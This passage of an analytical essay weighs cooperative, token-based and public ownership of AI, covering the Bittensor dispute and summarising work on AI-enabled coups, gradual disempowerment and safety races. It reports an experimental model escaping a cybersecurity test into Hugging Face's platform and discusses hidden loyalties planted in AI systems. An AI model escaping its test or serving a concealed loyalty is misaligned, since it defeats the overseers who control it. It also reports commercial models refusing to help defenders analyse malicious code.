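Some cooperatives already run shared computers or networks. Hostsharing, in Germany, hosts websites and other services for its members, and Som Connexió, in Spain, provides phone and internet connections. Scholz and Esposito call such projects experimental and modest in scale. Ordinary servers are far cheaper than AI chips and last longer, so these projects are weak evidence of whether members could finance a large AI cluster.

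The Gamayyar African Tech Workers Cooperative in Kenya is closer to a guild. Its content moderators, data labellers and engineers are exploring whether they can develop local AI models in a company they own.

### The Bittensor dispute

Supporters of Bittensor, the network that rewarded Covenant-72B's contributors, say nobody controls it. The network consists of projects called subnets, each with an owner and its own token. It regularly creates new units of its main currency, TAO, and divides them among the subnets, largely according to the market price of each subnet's token. These payments, called emissions, go to each subnet's owner and the people who contribute computing to it.

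Covenant AI ran three subnets on Bittensor, and its success with Covenant-72B helped raise the price of TAO by about 90% in March 2026. On 9 April its founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving the network. He accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control of it, as The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours.

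Steeves replied the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026):

| Dare's allegation | Steeves's reply | What is established |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended emissions to Covenant's subnets | He can't do that, but he sold some of their tokens, which affects emissions as anyone's sale would | He sold tokens; the two men disagree about the rest |
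| He timed large token sales to put pressure on Covenant | The sales were less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams | He sold tokens; his motive is disputed |
| He took away Covenant's power to moderate its own channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting criticism | He restricted Dare's powers for a time |
| He deprecated Covenant's infrastructure, marking it as obsolete | He isn't sure what this means | Nothing |
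| He controls the three-person group that approves network upgrades | He didn't answer | Three key holders control upgrades; who directs them is disputed |

Bittensor's own documents support part of Dare's case. Bittensor's *Governance* explains that changes to the network's rules go through three keys held by the Opentensor Foundation, and that token holders had no on-chain vote in mid-2026. In 2024 the documentation described the three key holders as foundation employees. A version from before the dispute said that any two of them could act together, and Bittensor itself called this a "centralized model".

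None of this proves that Steeves directs the key holders. A website called Tao Papers, which appeared on the day Dare left, claims that 38 of 41 upgrades came from infrastructure Steeves controlled and that the other two key holders signed within minutes. The crypto newsletter Unchained reported these claims as allegations.

Dare's own behaviour drew at least as much criticism. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* (2026) reports that he sold subnet tokens for about 37,000 TAO, worth roughly $10 million, within hours of his announcement. Many in the Bittensor community called this a "rug pull", in which a project's founder cashes in and abandons the investors. By some estimates, subnet tokens lost more than $300 million in value. MEXC's *Bittensor Co-Founder Apologizes as Covenant AI Exit Sends $TAO Crashing* (2026) reports that Steeves apologised to token holders on 11 April for their losses,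 and that contributors began reviving the three subnets from Covenant's published code.

Investors in Covenant's subnets held something like non-voting shares. They could profit if the price rose, but they couldn't stop Steeves from selling, Dare from leaving or the key holders from changing the rules. They could leave only by selling, and each sale lowered the price for the remaining investors. The work was better protected than the investors were, because the code was open and the weights were published, so other people could continue it without Covenant's permission.

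Bittensor has since made it possible for token holders to take over a subnet. Under the rules in Arbos (2026), in *The V431 Upgrade*, holders who lock up their tokens gradually earn a score called conviction. Once a subnet is more than a year old, the holder with the highest score can become its owner. Bittensor's *Releases* adds that since August 2026 a single holder has needed a score of at least 18% of the subnet's tokens. If someone locks up a share *s* permanently, the score after *t* days is about

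*s* × (1 − *e*^(−*t*/43))

A holder who locks up 20% of the tokens therefore reaches 18% after about 99 days. This resembles a corporate takeover more than a cooperative election, because anyone rich enough can buy the necessary tokens.

Steeves's team has also designed a voting system for the whole network. Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* would let up to 32 people review changes that the three key holders had approved. Sixteen seats would go to people among the largest stakeholders, and sixteen to owners of the subnets with the most valuable tokens. A change would take effect automatically unless it was blocked, which would take 17 votes if each seat had a different holder.

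In May, Steeves promised the new system for the summer, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. It was not running in early August, and Bittensor's list of releases up to October doesn't include it. Ordinary contributors would still have no vote if it launched.

### Proposals for shared ownership

BLOOM and Apertus were trained on public supercomputers, and Covenant-72B was trained by contributors paid in tokens. The member-owned cooperatives that Scholz and Esposito describe have not reached the scale of these projects. Scholz and Esposito want to connect the cooperatives into a "solidarity stack", in which workers, communities, cooperatives and public bodies own every layer of AI production. They would start with partnerships between cooperatives and local governments, shared technical standards, and open models such as Apertus. In *The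 Solidarity Stack*, Scholz also includes cooperative data centres and small language models.

Scholz and Esposito's precedent is the American rural electric cooperatives, which relied on cheap federal loans. The cooperative movement has about a billion members worldwide, so $30 from each would pay for a one-gigawatt AI data centre. But most members joined to buy groceries, save money or sell crops, and few would gain much from owning a tiny part of a data centre. Scholz and Esposito acknowledge that the movement's international alliance exists mainly to represent cooperatives, not to run shared computers. Their plan is mostly voluntary, but it probably needs public money for the most expensive layers.

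*Anarchist Automation* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), apparently a revision of an essay called "Peaceful Anarcho-Accelerationism", proposes a more radical "Liberation Stack" of shared energy, manufacturing, food, communication, knowledge and governance. Despite the title, Garrido-Merchán does not want to abolish the state, and he expects governments to pay for research and infrastructure that markets neglect. He would make goods that cost almost nothing to copy free to everyone, and guarantee a minimum of scarce necessities such as food and energy. Under this scheme, model weights would be free but chips would not.

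He also requires every layer to have at least two independent suppliers, so that users can always switch. Today's AI industry fails that test because ASML has a monopoly on lithography, which no voluntary association could easily break. Garrido-Merchán acknowledges that he offers a specification, not a theory of how societies would adopt it. He dropped the cryptocurrency schemes that were in an earlier draft because they give the most power to the wealthiest holders, an objection that applies well to Bittensor.

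In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski proposes a more limited project, a research commons where leading scientists could work on frontier AI without joining a private laboratory. It would combine public investment, philanthropy and contributions from companies. He accepts that it could not match the largest laboratories' budgets, but hopes that having fewer resources would push researchers towards ideas those laboratories overlook.

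Donors have a reason to pay for research they can all use, and the Huangs' gift of computing to the Marin project shows that some will. But Konwinski doesn't explain who would own the computers or decide how to use them. If donors can withdraw their chips, the researchers will stay independent only while the donors are willing to support them.

Existing AI companies could share ownership without building anything. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* cites Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that gave its employees shares with ten votes each. If all other shares carry one vote, employees who hold 10% of a company's shares on those terms have 53% of the votes. Another option is a "golden share", which lets an outside body block decisions that violate the company's mission. Companies could also jointly own infrastructure, as banks once did with Visa.

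These arrangements are cheap and voluntary, but the people who now control a company must agree to them. Anthropic's founders used a special share to keep a majority of the votes, so the legal tools exist. The Collective Intelligence Project warns that investors are wary of companies owned by trusts, which is a serious drawback for a business that needs billions of dollars for chips. Employees might not act in the public interest, since many stand to become rich if the company puts profit first.

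Furendal asks whether the public has a moral claim to own AI. One argument for such a claim is that companies built their models from data that everybody helped create. He thinks licence fees could compensate artists whose work developers used, without any change of ownership. Paying people for the data they produce in everyday life is harder, partly because they often agreed to a website's terms long before most people had heard of training data.

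He finds the case for collective ownership strongest where private AI companies could become powerful enough to threaten the institutions that protect justice and democracy. Regulation might then be too weak, because the companies could influence the regulators. But he notes that a political elite could abuse state ownership if the state isn't democratic.

Furendal considers several forms of collective ownership, including worker cooperatives, public investment funds and nationalisation, which does not require the owners' consent. He also suggests that governments offer prizes to developers who make their models freely available. Participation would be voluntary, so a company would take part only if the prize exceeded the profit it expected from keeping its model closed. Because the leading developers already take in so much revenue, a prize that governments could afford would be more likely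 to attract a developer that was behind them.

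## Whether wide ownership would be safer than narrow ownership

Furendal's case for collective ownership was strongest where private AI companies could threaten democracy, and several writers have described how that might happen. Others fear that if everyone had AI, a few reckless or malicious people could do enormous harm. Both fears could be justified, since changing the number of owners reduces some dangers and increases others.

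### How a small group could take power

Anyone who plans a coup needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working, and either group can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could do their work instead. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey nobody else. The head of an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that an army later buys. Or a few insiders could keep for themselves an AI far better than any person at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

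More owners would help against the insiders, because other groups would have equally capable AI. Hidden loyalties would also be less dangerous if an army bought its AI systems from several suppliers. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend sharing frontier models with several independent groups and buying critical systems from more than one company. However, a president could still have sole command of robot soldiers bought from many manufacturers.

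The economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a slower concentration of power that nobody plans. Governments that fear falling behind China exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, help finance them, and protect them from spies. They also limit competition so that the leading companies can afford the most ambitious research. With cheap capital and light regulation, AI companies buy up energy suppliers, chipmakers and software firms.

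A customer that has dismissed its staff and rebuilt its work around one company's AI can't easily leave, so the AI company can raise its prices and take most of the profit. It can also threaten to cut off a firm or a whole country, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. As wages shrink, governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies. In June 2026 Anthropic's customers lost two models overnight, but on the government's orders, so officials may have more power to cut off access than companies do.

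Carvalho's scenario depends on a lead that competitors can't close. Writing days after DeepSeek released R1, he accepts that AI companies would lose most of their leverage if powerful AI became cheap to develop and run. That leverage might return in another form if profits moved to companies that sell AI applications, much as Google and Facebook gained more from the internet boom than the suppliers of internet equipment did. Governments could also restrict powerful AI for security reasons, which would protect the companies that already have it.

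### When the powerful stop needing the public

Carvalho also argues that elites accepted public schools, pensions and wider voting rights partly because they needed workers and feared strikes and revolutions. If machines do the work and the policing, those reasons disappear, no matter how many AI companies there are.

He imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars and spends the profit on food and servants, paying several kinds of tax. With advanced AI, it could switch the factory to making robots that farm its land and clean its house. The family would then sell nothing and pay none of those taxes. A government could tax the factory itself, but only if the family lacked the power to prevent it.

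Governments might also find unrest easier to suppress. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition AI, and that these purchases worked.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI to oil. Governments funded mainly by oil often neglect their citizens because they don't need to tax people's work. AI could put every government and large company in a similar position.

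They imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work 20% faster and 10% better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. At first, most companies would hire fewer graduates rather than dismiss anyone. As AI improved, they would dismiss managers and eventually executives, because a company that kept them would lose to competitors that didn't. People without wages would then have little bargaining power with employers or governments.

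Competition causes the harm, because a monopolist could keep its staff out of loyalty or habit, while one of twenty rivals probably couldn't for long. The comparison with oil also offers some hope. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, probably because its institutions were already strong. But Norway's government still needed people for almost all other work.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without anyone seeking power, even if every AI did what its user asked. Economies and states serve people partly because people shop and vote, but perhaps mainly because neither can run without human work. US consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and wages, which fund much of that spending, are about 60%. If AI earns the money and makes the decisions, the economy can grow while serving people less and less.

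Competition again drives the process. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments may beat one whose managers check every decision, and a state may automate its ministries to keep up with its neighbours. Taxing AI companies to give everyone an income can protect people but move the problem elsewhere, because citizens then depend on the government just as it stops depending on their taxes. Wealth taxes and public funds have the same weakness unless people receive capital that the government can't easily take back.

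Spreading shares more widely might not be enough either. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Berle and Means described shareholders who left decisions to managers. If managers in turn leave decisions to AI because it works too fast for them to check, millions of people could own companies that nobody controls.

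Wide access could even speed up another danger, that people stop learning. Carvalho considers a student deciding whether to learn to program. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode did about as well as the median entrant in coding contests, and its successor beat 85% of entrants in 2023. That gives the student less reason to start. If fewer people learn, AI doesn't have to improve as much to replace them.

### What could go wrong with many owners

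One malicious user is enough to do harm with a dangerous model. Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months on the British government's tests, so anyone with enough chips can soon have skills that only a few laboratories have today. Hedlin notes that users can often remove the protections in an open-weight model, and *Local AI Governance* adds that regulators can't see the models people run on their own computers.

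Mistakenly releasing a model is also harder to correct than mistakenly withholding it, because a developer can publish a withheld model later but can't take back a published one. Concentrated power may be irreversible too. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, warns that centralised means may never lead to a decentralised future, just as violent revolutions often lead to authoritarian governments.

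Competing developers may also take more risks than a single one would. Suppose twenty firms have equally good models, and the first to release earns $10 billion. Safety tests take three months. If all twenty run the tests, each has a one-in-twenty chance of being first, for an expected gain of $500 million. If one firm skips the tests, it is sure to be first, but it has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs the public $200 billion and leaves the firm with nothing. Its expected gain is $9 billion, so it skips the tests, even though the expected cost to the public is $20 billion. A monopolist would earn the $10 billion anyway, so it has no reason to take the risk.

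With two firms, running the tests is worth $5 billion to each and skipping them is still worth $9 billion, so cutting the number of firms from twenty to two would not end this race. Requiring every firm to run the tests would end it, and so would making firms pay for the damage, if they could afford to. A national monopoly might still race against another country's.

Such rules need someone to obey them, and Hu and Rong (2026) point out in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* that every major framework for governing AI assumes an identifiable developer or operator. They divide decentralised AI into six layers, including training, compute and ownership, and argue that partial decentralisation in several layers together creates a "governance vacuum". If strangers trained a model on pooled computers, dozens of hosts ran it and thousands of token holders owned it, a regulator might find nobody able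 to switch it off. However, real networks can be less decentralised than they appear, as Bittensor's three key holders show.

### Wider scrutiny and better defences

In the summer of 2026, an experimental model that OpenAI had kept private broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's platform. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions made them refuse to analyse some of the malicious code. So it used a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone could download.

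One incident can't show which kind of model helps defenders more often, and developers of closed models could loosen their restrictions for people they trust. Some already give special access to researchers who study defence. But Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study attacks find this access much harder to get.

Open weights also let outsiders look for faults that a developer has missed or concealed, such as the hidden loyalties that Davidson and his co-authors fear. Outsiders can run as many tests as they like on the weights, though a hidden loyalty still isn't easy to find, especially without the training data.

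The computer scientist Ion Stoica told Hall that restricting American developers probably wouldn't keep similar models from malicious people elsewhere. His argument is convincing for abilities that open models already have, but weaker for a new ability that only one or two closed laboratories have, because even a few months' delay gives others time to prepare.

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) framed the choice as a balance between defending society and giving it the means to defend itself. *The Intelligence Curse* lists several such means. Companies that make DNA to order could screen customers' requests, cities could monitor sewage for new diseases, and programmers could use AI to rewrite old, insecure software. Governments often seize new powers after a disaster, so Drago and Laine hope that these defences would also remove the main reason for centralising AI. Most of the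 defences would also protect people who hadn't paid for them, so Olson's free-rider problem applies, and Drago and Laine want governments to fund the work.

Drago and Laine also want developers to build tools that make workers more productive, so that many people can earn money and acquire a stake in AI before machines can do everything. In April 2025 they thought AI would need almost seven years to complete month-long software tasks with 80% accuracy, based on task length doubling every seven months. If it doubles every 5.5 months, as Mozilla reports, AI would get there in about five and a half years, which would give people until late 2030 to acquire that stake.

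Hedlin proposes that the US government pay for safer open models instead of banning open models. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers who deliver open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. It would pay only on delivery and take no shares. The plan depends on researchers finding protections that users can't easily remove.

### How much a scenario can establish

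Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk and doesn't claim it is likely. Each step added to a story makes it less probable, though often more convincing. If a scenario needs five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the scenario has about a 33% chance. However, the same outcome could come about in other ways, so it may be more likely than any one scenario that leads to it. Kulveit and colleagues rely less on a particular sequence of events, because they describe pressures that act on several institutions at once.

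*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. But if governments failed and consumers had little to spend, companies might be unable to finance new data centres or keep chip factories running. Carvalho's argument has a similar problem, since he thinks GDP could fall sharply even as the AI companies grow stronger.

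A scenario is more useful for finding out what an outcome depends on than for estimating how likely it is. Carvalho, for example, supposes that AI is cheap and asks which dangers remain. Scenarios can't settle whether a coup is more likely than a disaster caused by misuse, because nobody has a record of either from which to calculate a rate. Measurements could narrow the disagreement over time. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes.

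### Few developers, many authorities

A government could license a few developers, supervise them closely and make them serve every customer on equal terms. The public could then use AI, and officials could withdraw a dangerous model. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine object that such an authority would control both technological progress and the means of production. They compare it to the Soviet state, which was supposed to wither away but gave Stalin the power to impose some of the harshest policies in history.

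The danger is smaller if several bodies can block a decision. Carvalho proposes filling some seats in the legislature by lot, so that ordinary citizens can defend their interests against an elite tied to the AI companies. He also wants democracies outside the United States to develop their own AI. Competition authorities, he argues, should trace how much of the economy one investor controls, including through pyramids of companies like those the Van Sweringen brothers built.

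Alex Chalmers argues in Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* that freedom depends less on keeping power small than on making it accountable to more than one authority. He builds on Ostrom's principle of small groups nested inside bigger ones. In eastern Spain, for example, farmers' associations divide the water in each canal, and a weekly court in Valencia settles disputes between communities.

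For AI, medical bodies could refuse to certify practices that use unsafe tools, insurers could charge more for careless use, and public bodies could refuse to buy systems that don't meet professional standards. Governments would handle the few problems that these groups can't, including securing model weights and limiting dangerous capabilities. In *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Belshaw describes this as decentralisation within a framework that allows intervention when things go wrong.

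Chalmers admits that none of this would change who owns frontier AI. He also relies on professions to act in the public interest, but one reader replied that workers may call AI unsafe when they really fear for their jobs, and craft guilds sometimes resisted new machines for similar reasons. Governments would have to step in before a developer published a dangerous model's weights, since they could do much less afterwards.

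### One model, three kinds of ownership

Someone with a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software could report the flaws for repair or use them to break in. The model might belong to one firm, to twenty, or to everyone who can rent the chips to run it.

A single firm could report flaws for months before anyone else found them. It could also hide the most useful ones, sell them to a government, or charge hospitals whatever it liked for protection. Outsiders without a comparable model would struggle to notice. Davidson and his co-authors worry about this kind of exclusive access.

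If twenty firms own advanced AI, the other nineteen might find a flaw that one is hiding. If each has a 10% chance of finding it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^19, or about 86%. That chance would be lower if the firms' models resembled each other and missed the same flaws. But a thief or a corrupt employee could take the model from any of twenty places. If each firm has a 1% chance of losing control of the model in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

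| | One firm | Twenty firms | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that another holder finds a hidden flaw within a year | 0% | 86% | Almost 100% |
| Chance that the model escapes within a year | 1% | 18% | Already public |
| Pressure to release before others do | Weak, except from abroad | Strong | None for this model |
| Who could withdraw it | The firm or its government | A government, or all the firms together | Nobody |

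If everyone has the model, a small hospital can check its own software without asking permission, but attackers have the model too. The outcome then depends on how quickly people install fixes. Suppose programmers write all the fixes on the first day, 10% of computers never get them, and each month half of the other computers that are still vulnerable get them. If the model is released on the first day, every computer is vulnerable. If the release is delayed by four months, 16% are still vulnerable, and if it is delayed by seven months, 11% are. A longer delay helps very little, because the figure can't fall below 10%.

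For this model, a few months of restricted use followed by wide release looks safer than permanent secrecy or immediate publication. Open-weight models are already about that far behind closed ones at hacking, but the delay helps only if the firms with early access report the flaws they find. A public authority could require them to, though a government might prefer to keep some flaws secret for its own spying, so rival firms or a court would need the power to check the authority.

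The 10% of computers that never receive repairs need a different remedy. Drago and Laine would have AI rewrite the old software, and under Chalmers's approach an insurer could refuse to cover a hospital that still used it. Neither remedy would protect the jobs of people who find software flaws, because their employers could replace them with the model whether one firm, twenty firms or everyone owned it.
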